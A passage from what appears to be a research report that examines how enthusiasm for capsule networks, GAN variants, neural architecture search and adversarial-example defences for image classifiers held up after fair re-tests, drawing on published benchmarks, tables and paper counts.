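- Routing in the middle layers hardly varied. A capsule in the second or third layer effectively had fewer than two destinations, whatever the image.
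- When the team rotated, resized or shifted an image, the lengths of the capsule vectors changed. In a viewpoint-independent parse tree only the directions should have changed.
- In the fourth layer 63% of capsules were dead, meaning that their output stayed near zero for all images. In another model, with five routing layers, one layer had 29 dead capsules out of 32.

Capsules die when their output and their outgoing matrix are both close to zero, because the corrections to each are then too small for either to recover. The training signal for the matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the signal for the capsule depends on the size of the matrix. This does not happen in the final layer because the training objective acts on it directly.

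Deeper capsule networks were less accurate. On affNIST, the best models with one and two routing layers both scored 88%, while the best with six scored 83%. On CIFAR-10, the best two-layer model scored 79% and the best four-layer model scored 69%.

Mitterreiter and colleagues also report that fixed, equal coefficients beat routing by agreement. Their affNIST results support this, with 92% against 88% for the two best models, but their CIFAR-10 results don't. Among the leading CIFAR-10 models they list, equal coefficients at best tied with routing, and in several deeper models accuracy fell to about 20% or less. Routing by agreement evidently had some use, but it didn't produce the hierarchy it was meant to produce, which is more serious than losing a few points of accuracy.

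The original design's parameter count also grew very quickly with image size. Its routing layer needed 1.5 million parameters for MNIST. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that it would need 44 billion for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A different front end avoids this growth, and one capsule variant from 2019 reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet. By 2022 the best convolutional networks and transformers (networks built on a mechanism called attention) had reached about 90%.

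### Hardware as a rival explanation

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) blamed the tools for the difficulty of scaling capsule networks, which they had run into in their own work. Nearly all machine learning runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many calculations at once, and each operation needs a carefully tuned program called a kernel. Engineers write good kernels for the few operations that popular models use. Barham and Isard argue that chips favour a small set of large, fixed kernels, and that relying on these kernels shapes how everyone writes models.

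Capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on accelerators. The most practical workaround was to build them from operations that the standard software, TensorFlow and PyTorch, already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, reports that, as a result, a capsule model with about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of a convolutional network ran much more slowly and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

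Capsules therefore saved arithmetic in theory but were less efficient in practice, which must have discouraged people from trying variants. The survey concludes that nobody could properly test capsules at scale until these limits were gone. Marchisio and colleagues had designed a chip for running trained capsule networks that outperformed an optimised GPU version, so custom hardware was possible in principle. But a new chip is expensive, and the CIFAR-10 results gave little reason to pay for one.

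Gu and colleagues found that removing the routing made CapsNet more accurate on affNIST. Slow hardware cannot explain this result, because their networks were small enough to train on existing machines. If hardware had been the main obstacle, capsules should have clearly outperformed other networks on small problems, where speed hardly matters. Faster chips would not fix dead capsules either.

Part of the computational load also comes from the routing algorithm itself. For n input and n output vectors of d numbers each, Mitterreiter and colleagues estimate that routing takes on the order of n²d² operations, and attention n²d + nd². With n and d both 64, that is about 16.8 million for routing and 0.5 million for attention, a ratio of 32. These expressions leave out constant factors, so the real ratio will differ, but a better kernel would not change how fast the gap grows with n and d.

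The evidence therefore suggests that the 2017 design was the main cause of failure, and that the hardware made a fix harder to find. The evidence is weaker against the broader idea that a vision system should represent parts and wholes explicitly. Mitterreiter and colleagues limited their conclusions largely to routing by agreement and its close relatives, partly because nobody has defined a capsule precisely enough to test every kind. Hinton proposed a successor without routing, called GLOM, in 2021, but two years later no one had implemented it.

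### Attention fell before the thorough tests

Few counts of capsule network papers exist. One search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, found 170 papers, with a peak of 50 in 2019 and an 86% fall in the years after. The search clearly missed some papers, so its count is only a proxy. The fall was probably spread over several years, because if no year exceeded 50 papers and the topic only took off in late 2017, at least about 70 of the 170 must have come after the peak.

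Xi, Bing and Jin reported that capsule networks had trouble with more complex data in December 2017, only two months after the original paper, according to Mitterreiter and colleagues. In 2019, the peak year, Paik, Kwak and Kim found that extra depth did not improve several kinds of capsule network and that the routing algorithms did not increase classification accuracy. The component-by-component comparison by Gu and colleagues did not appear until 2021, more than three years after the first results, and the study of parse trees did not appear until 2023, more than five years after them.

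Attention to capsule networks had therefore already fallen when the most thorough tests came out, so those tests cannot have caused the decline, though they can explain why researchers were right to leave. The earlier warnings may have contributed, along with unpublished failures and the difficulty of running the models. A retrospective by Air Street Press, an investor's publication, adds that capsules were hard to tune and had no library of pretrained models, but judges that people might have tolerated these problems if capsules had performed better. Noor (2025), in *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?*, dates transformers' success on large vision benchmarks to about 2021, which is too late for competition from them to have started the decline.

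Capsule networks remain in use mostly where data are scarce. *Learning with Capsules* describes their use in medical scans, machine-fault detection and the analysis of satellite-style images that record many wavelengths, usually with the original routing. In one study of brain tumours, a capsule network was 90.9% accurate and the best convolutional network 88.3% when both received a rough outline of the tumour. Without the outline, the capsule network was 78% accurate. Gains of this size need the same care over baselines as the MNIST results. Stronger evidence that capsules can scale comes from a team that restricted routing to nearby positions. Its network processed medical images of 512 by 512 pixels with about 1.5 million parameters, and beat leading networks on five datasets by a standard measure of overlap.

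Newer work often keeps the vectors and changes the routing. Noor describes a 2021 network that replaced the routing loop with attention and used only 2% of the original CapsNet's parameters, and a 2025 model, SISA-CapsNet, which also uses attention. But *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) still builds on the 2017 algorithm, and *Advancing Medical Decision-Making with AI*, a December 2025 review of medical imaging, covers capsule networks for brain tumours, liver cancer and diabetic eye disease.

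## GAN variants and neural architecture search: what equal comparisons found

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and neural architecture search are better cases than capsule networks for testing whether a disappointing comparison slows publication. Researchers re-tested both much earlier, while the most thorough tests of capsule networks came too late to affect that topic's popularity.

### Two networks in competition

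A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image x and estimates the probability that it is real. Both networks train on one quantity, V, which D tries to maximise and G tries to minimise:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. D raises V by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. G lowers V by producing images to which D gives high probabilities. As *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) recounts, Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that this game reaches its optimum exactly when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. D's best output is then ½ for every image.

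Real GANs often fail to converge. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the game converges if both players can change their functions directly, but in practice each can only adjust the parameters of a network. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees no longer hold in that case, and that the networks can cycle instead of settling.

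A game in which each player controls one number shows how cycling happens. One player chooses a to make the product a·b small, and the other chooses b to make it large. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. If both take steps of size η in the direction that helps them most, a becomes a − ηb and b becomes b + ηa. The square of their distance from the equilibrium then grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium and are 64% further from it after 100 steps.

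The other common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the training objective in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. The discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary does that, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past the boundary, without covering the full variety of the data.

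A third difficulty comes at the start of training, when the generated images are so poor that D confidently rejects them and G gets almost no signal. To fix this, G is usually trained to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Suppose D gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real. With respect to the raw score that D converts into a probability, the original objective has a slope of 0.01 and the replacement has a slope of 0.99, so G receives a correction 99 times as strong.

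Researchers proposed separate fixes for each of these problems. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) attributes the "plethora" of new losses, architectures and other modifications to GANs' success in many applications and the lack of a measure of how they failed. Without such a measure, it was hard to show that a new variant was no better than the last one.

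### Seven GANs with equal tuning

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven GANs that differed mainly in their loss, the quantity each network is trained to minimise. Six shared one architecture. The seventh, BEGAN, needs a different kind of discriminator, so the team built one of about the same size. For each combination of GAN and dataset, they tried 100 random settings of training options such as the learning rate, then retrained the GAN with the best setting 50 times from different random starts and averaged the results, leaving out extreme outliers. Repeating the experiments on one GPU would take almost seven years.

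Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, for which lower is better. An existing image classifier converts every image into a list of features. FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features between real images (r) and generated ones (g):

FID = |μ(r) − μ(g)|² + Tr(Σ(r) + Σ(g) − 2(Σ(r)Σ(g))^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a collapsed generator matches the mean but has a standard deviation of 0.5, its FID is 0² + 1.5² = 2.25, all of it due to the missing variety. FID can't detect copying, so a GAN that had stored every training image would get a perfect score.

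| GAN | What is distinctive about it | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | Original objective | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| NS GAN | G maximises log D(G(z)) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | Squared errors replace logarithms | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | D gives an unbounded score | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | WGAN with a penalty on D's slope | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
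| DRAGAN | Slope penalty near the real images | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | D compresses and rebuilds images | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models could reach similar scores with enough tuning. They found no evidence that any of them consistently beat NS GAN, from the original 2014 work. But their average scores vary more than this suggests. WGAN scored better than NS GAN on all four datasets, although by only 0.1 on MNIST, and scores on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, range from 30.0 to 65.6. The table better supports a narrower claim, that no loss was best on every dataset. WGAN GP scored best on CelebA and worst on MNIST.

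Unequal tuning can explain why many variants looked like improvements when they were new. Suppose two loss functions are equally good, and their scores from random settings follow the same bell curve. On average, the best of five tries will be 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 better. A team that tries 100 settings for its own loss and five for the older one will report an average gain of about 1.3 standard deviations when there is no real difference. Lucic and colleagues recommended comparing the whole distribution of results at a fixed compute budget instead of the best score.

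They also acknowledged that using one architecture and small images limited their conclusions. Larger networks and harder data might widen the differences between losses. But the habits they criticised persisted. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark that can reproduce 30 existing GANs, still identified practices that led to unfair evaluations.

### Diffusion models win on quality

A diffusion model has no opponent. Its developers add random noise ε to a training image, and the network ε_θ receives the noisy image x(t) and the noise level t and predicts what they added. Training minimises the squared error

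|ε_θ(x(t), t) − ε|²

The training target doesn't shift as the network improves, so training avoids the main source of instability in GANs. The model needs many passes through the network to turn pure noise into a new image.

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that GANs were ahead because researchers had refined GAN architectures more thoroughly and because GANs could trade some variety for better individual images. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore tested a series of changes to the diffusion architecture, including building blocks from BigGAN, a leading GAN of 2018. They also added classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier pushes each step towards images of the desired class. Stronger guidance gives more convincing images but less variety.

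The table gives FID on ImageNet photographs at three sizes.

| Image size in pixels | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion without guidance | Diffusion with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model did clearly worse than BigGAN-deep at the two larger image sizes, but with guidance it did better at all three and covered more of the data. At 256 × 256 pixels, the guided model's recall, the fraction of real images that resemble something the model produces, was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for BigGAN-deep. Its precision, the fraction of its images that look like real data, was slightly lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.87.

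This comparison was less equal than the one by Lucic and colleagues. Dhariwal and Nichol used the same code and reference data to score all the images they could obtain, but they compared a newly optimised diffusion model with GANs that other teams had trained earlier. At the smallest size, another GAN, LOGAN, had reached 3.36, much closer to the winning 2.97. Dhariwal and Nichol also argued that GANs were hard to scale up, but they compared finished models and didn't measure how GANs respond to more computing power.

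GANs kept a large advantage in speed. They produce an image in one pass through the network, while the diffusion results in the table took 250. Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model reached an FID of 5.44 at 256 × 256 pixels with only 25 passes, still beating BigGAN-deep, but they acknowledged that GANs remained faster. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), which describes diffusion models as the new trend, found that StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN with 166 million parameters, gave results comparable to those of DiT, a later diffusion model with 675 million. Image quality therefore doesn't fully explain why researchers preferred diffusion models. Easier training and better coverage of the data probably also mattered.

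### Had GANs reached their limit?

Huang and colleagues tested whether GANs could still be improved. They observed that even recent GANs used a network design much like one from 2015, while diffusion models had adopted a decade of advances in computer vision. The GANs' older components could therefore explain much of the apparent gap between the two methods.

They first changed the loss so that the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. This keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can no longer succeed by getting its images across a single boundary. They also penalised steep slopes in the discriminator's output on both real and generated images, and proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee success from a random start, so they also tried the loss on Stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 distinct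 kinds of image.

| Loss | Slope penalty on real images only | Slope penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Training failed | 693 of 1,000 kinds |
| Relative to a real image | Training failed | 1,000 of 1,000 kinds |

Next they removed the special features from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, and rebuilt it in stages. They gave each version the same short training on photographs of faces.

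| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped of its special features | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With an updated overall architecture | 9.95 |
| With updated building blocks as well | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only 15% of the improvement from 12.46 to 7.05, and the newer architecture accounts for the rest. Researchers had proposed many GAN losses but had changed the architecture little, even though there was more to gain from it. Huang and colleagues say the loss also helped indirectly, because its stability let them change the architecture without the usual tricks.

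After full training, their model, R3GAN, scored 2.75 on the faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 in one pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, scored 2.23 in 79 passes. R3GAN's images were about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less so.

GANs had evidently not reached their limit on small images when most attention moved elsewhere. It is less clear whether they could have matched diffusion models on the tasks that made diffusion models popular. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or large-scale text-to-image generation. They presented it as a simple baseline and did not claim that it beat every existing model.

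### Letting a program design the network

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a network's structure, such as the type of each layer and the connections between layers. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define the task as

minimise L_val(w*(a), a) over all a in A, where w*(a) = argmin L_train(w, a)

A is the set of possible architectures, a is one of them, and w stands for its parameters. The inner problem is to train architecture a as well as possible on the training data. The outer problem is to find the architecture with the lowest error on separate validation data. A NAS method has three parts.

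- The *search space* is the set A. Many methods search only for a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it in a fixed outer structure. Even so, the space that the method DARTS uses contains about 10^18 architectures.
- The *search strategy* decides which architectures to try. It may use reinforcement learning, evolution or random choice, among other approaches.
- The *evaluation* estimates how good each candidate is, ideally without training it fully.

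Most of the computation in early neural architecture search went to evaluating candidate architectures. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used a controller network to choose an architecture's settings one at a time, such as filter height, filter width and number of filters. They trained each resulting network for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and rewarded the controller according to that network's validation accuracy. They trained 12,800 architectures this way, using 800 GPUs at once. A 2018 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, puts the duration at three to four weeks, which comes to between 46 and 61 years on a single GPU.

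The best network had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs on which capsule networks had done poorly. Zoph and Le report that this was 0.09 percentage points better than an earlier model with a similar design, though their own table includes a human-designed network with an error of 3.46%. The result was appealing because a program had done nearly as well as experts, and many researchers then tried to reduce the computation the search needed.

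Weight sharing reduced computation the most. Researchers train one large network that contains all the candidate architectures, instead of training thousands of networks separately. Each candidate uses a subset of the large network's connections and their parameters, so a single training run gives a rough score for every candidate. The scores are rough because parameters that suit the large network as a whole may not suit a particular candidate.

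### Random search as a competitor

A search strategy is worth its complexity only if it beats choosing architectures at random. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) noted that earlier comparisons had barely tested random search. On CIFAR-10, one team had tried a single random architecture and another 24.

Li and Talwalkar tested two stronger versions of random search. The first used early stopping. It trained many random architectures for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 epochs, evaluating more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. The second drew architectures at random but scored them with weight sharing. DARTS, the leading method in their comparison, also shares weights, but it treats the choice between operations as a mixture and improves that mixture step by step.

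| Method | Average error on CIFAR-10 | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, published result | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |

DARTS beat the earlier baseline by 0.53 percentage points, but it beat random search with weight sharing by only 0.09, about the same size as the variation between training runs. Five-sixths of its apparent benefit therefore came from the weakness of the earlier baseline.

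The comparison is biased towards random search. Li and Talwalkar kept adjusting the settings of their weight-sharing method until it matched DARTS, and its final network had 4.3 million parameters, compared with 3.3 million for DARTS. The results are mainly evidence against elaborate search strategies, but they are also evidence for weight sharing, which came from NAS research.

A second test, on predicting English text, showed how much luck could affect such rankings. Random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5 (lower is better), ahead of the 55.7 published for DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their search with new random seeds, the result was 56.5. This 1.0 gap between runs of the same method was five times the 0.2 gap between the two methods. They also examined 12 papers on new NAS methods from leading conferences since 2018. None could be exactly reproduced from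 the published material, because all lacked at least the random seeds and several had no code.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, made the comparison broader. They tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each method, they picked eight architectures at random from its own search space and had the method find another eight, then trained both groups in the same way. Their measure was the relative improvement over the random group:

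RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks

In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks were worse than the random ones. The average improvement across all 40 was only 0.14%. One method, PDARTS, was better than random on every dataset, by 0.20% to 1.20%.

These percentages make the successes look somewhat smaller than they were. PDARTS improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.52%, or about half a percentage point. If the random networks were about 97% accurate, as was typical of the DARTS search space, PDARTS eliminated roughly one error in six. But most methods didn't deliver such gains consistently, which is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned these methods on CIFAR-10 and that the settings didn't suit other data.

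They then looked for the source of the high accuracy that NAS papers had reported. They fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the available operations with deliberately poor ones lowered the average by just 0.18 points, while the choice of training procedure changed accuracy by more than three points. With the best procedure, one of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record. Most of the performance came from the search space and the training procedure, both designed by human experts, so the search itself could add little.

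The small differences also made it hard to identify the best architecture. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so a pair of architectures kept the same order only about 74% of the time. Many methods also search with a small network and then build a larger one, but changing the number of cells in the network moved some architectures up to 18 places in the ranking of 32.

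### Publication after the re-tests

Neither topic shows a clear drop in activity after its re-tests.

| | GANs | Neural architecture search |
|---|---|---|
| Work that started the growth | 2014 | November 2016 |
| Re-tests | November 2017 and July 2018 | February and December 2019 |
| Later activity | Almost 2,400 patent families in 2023 | Over 1,000 papers in about two years from 2020 |
| Rival for the same task | Diffusion models, ahead from May 2021 | No obvious one |

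The evidence is clearest for NAS. White and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,000 papers released since 2020, after the re-tests by Li and Talwalkar and by Yang and colleagues had appeared. The criticism did influence how people worked. White and colleagues describe a large push for more reproducible research, beginning with NAS-Bench-101 in 2019. This benchmark stores results for 423,624 architectures, so researchers can compare search strategies by looking up scores instead of training networks. Such tools probably made it easier to publish on NAS.

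It is harder to tell when interest in NAS fell, or how far. Khanbayov and Kurban's list of 20 leading topics for 2017 to 2025 includes neither NAS nor GANs, but this is weak evidence of decline because their ranking favours recent growth. Large language models may have made NAS less attractive, because training even one is expensive and comparing thousands of designs is infeasible. But by 2022, researchers had also created NAS search spaces based on GPT and BERT, two families of language model.

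Three and a half years passed between the first re-test of GANs, by Lucic and colleagues, and the paper by Dhariwal and Nichol. Some of the best-known GANs appeared in that time, including BigGAN in 2018 and StyleGAN2 in 2020. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that GANs still held the record on most image-generation tasks. Lucic and colleagues had ranked losses for one fixed architecture, so their results gave no reason to think that GANs as a whole had stopped improving.

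Patents give a rough idea of what happened next. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Global development* counts almost 9,700 GAN patent families (groups of filings for the same invention) between 2014 and 2023, about a quarter of them in 2023. Growth was moderate in the last three of those years, while patents on diffusion models grew much faster. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after receiving it, so the slowdown reflects applications from around mid-2019 to mid-2022. Some of the slowdown may have begun before diffusion models took the lead. Patents also follow commercial use, which can continue long after researchers have moved on.

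GANs therefore fit the description of a displaced topic reasonably well, though it is uncertain when their decline began. The rapid growth in papers on diffusion models after 2022 also fits. If re-tests had driven researchers away, the effect should have been visible by 2019 or 2020, when GANs were still setting records. Huang and colleagues do say that GANs' reputation for unstable training has done lasting damage to research on them, but that reputation came more from everyday experience with the method than from formal comparisons.

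### Old problems, new methods

Most of the seven losses that Lucic and colleagues compared were prominent only briefly, but the oldest idea among them lasted. The StyleGAN series used the 2014 loss in which the generator G maximises log D(G(z)), and added a slope penalty. R3GAN also keeps the original GAN's logarithmic function but changes what the discriminator compares. Later GAN researchers thus made little use of many of the alternatives, as one would expect if the re-test was right.

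Research on image generation continued after GANs lost their dominance, and its methods have kept changing. Du and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, two early successes among diffusion models, faded from their collection of papers while DiT and flow matching became more common. Flow matching, a newer way of training a network to turn noise into data, rose from 30 papers in 2024 to 118 in 2025 at the conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, while video generation rose from 20 to 84. Some ideas from GANs also survived in combination with diffusion models. Dhariwal and Nichol mention earlier work in which a GAN-like setup improved the samples from a diffusion model.

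Turnover in this area would look very high if we counted loss functions, but counting model families would show one major replacement in about ten years, and counting papers on image generation would show none. In NAS, likewise, search strategies moved from reinforcement learning and evolution towards weight sharing within a few years, but the aim of automating network design is much older. White and colleagues trace it to at least the late 1980s and say that it attracted little attention until Zoph and Le's paper, more than 25 years later.

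## Adversarial robustness: a problem that outlasted its proposed solutions

Re-tests of GANs and neural architecture search showed that many new methods were little better than older ones. Re-tests of defences against adversarial examples showed that most of the defences hardly worked at all. Researchers kept publishing on the subject because the problem was still unsolved. Some saw it as an ordinary machine learning topic and others as part of AI safety, so the two groups' interest in the same problem can be compared.

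### Small changes that fool a classifier

In the most studied kind of adversarial example, each part of an image may change only by a limited amount. Let x be an image with the correct label y, f the classifier and δ the change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here i indexes the numbers that make up the image, one for each pixel and colour, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ε = 8/255. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a stored value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the model.

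Thousands of tiny changes to an image can together change how it is classified. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.017. An image with a total of 0.5 would easily remain a "cat" under random noise, but the attack would make its total negative.

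Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed alignment researchers a photograph of a tabby cat in a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading model had correctly classified the photograph with 88% confidence. After a change that people could barely see, the model classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training, the main defence, makes the loss small for the worst permitted change to each image:

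minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that |δᵢ| ≤ ε

E is the average over the training images. The two parts of the formula pull in opposite directions, with an attacker choosing δ to raise the loss and the developer choosing θ to lower it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a standard recipe:

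1. Start from a small random change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each number should move to raise the loss. Move each number by 2/255 in that direction.
3. If any number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered image.

Each round of training takes about nine times as much compute with the attack. The attack finds a harmful change to the input, but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness.

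Researchers test the finished model with similar attacks. Its *robust accuracy* is the percentage of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack can make this figure too high by missing adversarial examples.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that the ICLR conference had accepted that year, and got past seven of them. The usual fault was that the defence made the gradient in step 2 useless. Standard attacks then failed, although adversarial examples were still there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains the three ways this can happen:

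- A defence *shatters* the gradient if it includes an operation with no usable slope, or one that causes numerical errors.
- It makes the gradient *stochastic* if it changes the network or the input at random, so that each calculation gives a different direction.
- It makes the gradient *explode or vanish* if it passes the image through a network many times in a row, so that the signal becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing.

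Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each of these. In early 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al.) gave detailed advice on testing defences. A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) tested thirteen more defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be clearly yes. Testing had improved in one respect, since ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. But the attacks were too weak, and the defences failed in basically the same way as those of 2018, despite long arguments in the papers that they would not.

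Carlini gave three reasons why the pattern continued. First, good testing is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Second, there were too few qualified reviewers, and each of the three conferences was getting between 50 and 100 submitted defences, so a few flawed ones would get through by luck. Third, a team that broke its own defence after six months of work would have nothing to publish.

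The 2018 figure of seven out of nine is probably a better guide to how often published defences fail than the 2020 figure of thirteen out of thirteen, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the 2020 defences for looking interesting. Most defences have had no such test. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) used software to find 1,652 arXiv papers that may be about defences, and mentions just over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, about 2% of the total.

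Leading venues were still publishing flawed defences in about 2024, when Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published that year at a top security conference. The defenders' own attack had made the model more accurate instead of less. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

By 2020 researchers had a common test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no adjustment for each defence. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard with AutoAttack as its standard measure. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from about 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the most recent record. All the figures below are for changes of up to 8/255.

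| Year | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Same model's accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 93.6% |

The 2018 entry is adversarial training, which survived, unlike most defences of its time, and became the basis for later records. In the talk to alignment researchers, Carlini said that progress had levelled off after 2020, whereas a straight line through the earlier results would have reached roughly 90% by the time of the talk. This is a fair description of 2021 and 2022, since no model on the leaderboard beat the March 2021 record until 2023. But the record then rose by almost nine points in two years, and over the whole period the share of images on which the best model failed fell from 56% to 25%.

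Much of the later gain came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 by training on 300 million artificial images, while the original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. They also fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs to predict what more data and larger models would achieve. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

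In a small test by the same team, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that estimate is right, the best model is about 15 points short of a realistic maximum, not 25, and part of the problem lay in the rule for which changes were permitted.

A fixed test can also overestimate robustness. One defence from NeurIPS 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record at the time, but a further attack reduced the score to 64.20%. The defence added a component to an existing model that scored 66.56% without it, so the component had apparently made the model slightly less robust.

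Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. The record holder misclassifies 6.4% of them, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%. Bunzel finds that 98 robust models are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A good part of the gap is therefore due to the robust models' older or weaker architectures.

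All 98 models in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers may just have stopped submitting their models, but either way, competition on this benchmark seems to have almost ended. The original problem of resisting small, bounded changes to small photographs is unsolved but nearly dormant.

### Paper counts kept rising after the failures

The wider topic remains active. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2019) counted over 1,000 papers as of August 2019, with more than one new paper a day. By about 2024 the total was over 9,000, and Carlini's running list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Researchers kept working on the topic after a second round of defences was broken in February 2020. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) called the subject "more active than ever" and found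 over 400 papers in three years at six leading venues.

A group at Waseda University in Japan has continued the list, using a program trained on Carlini's entries to select papers (*New pages*). The program found 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, or eight a day, including 226 in August 2026. Carlini's list had grown by roughly 4,000 between the 2024 talk and its last update, probably in little more than a year. Output has therefore levelled off or fallen a little, though the new selection method could also explain the change.

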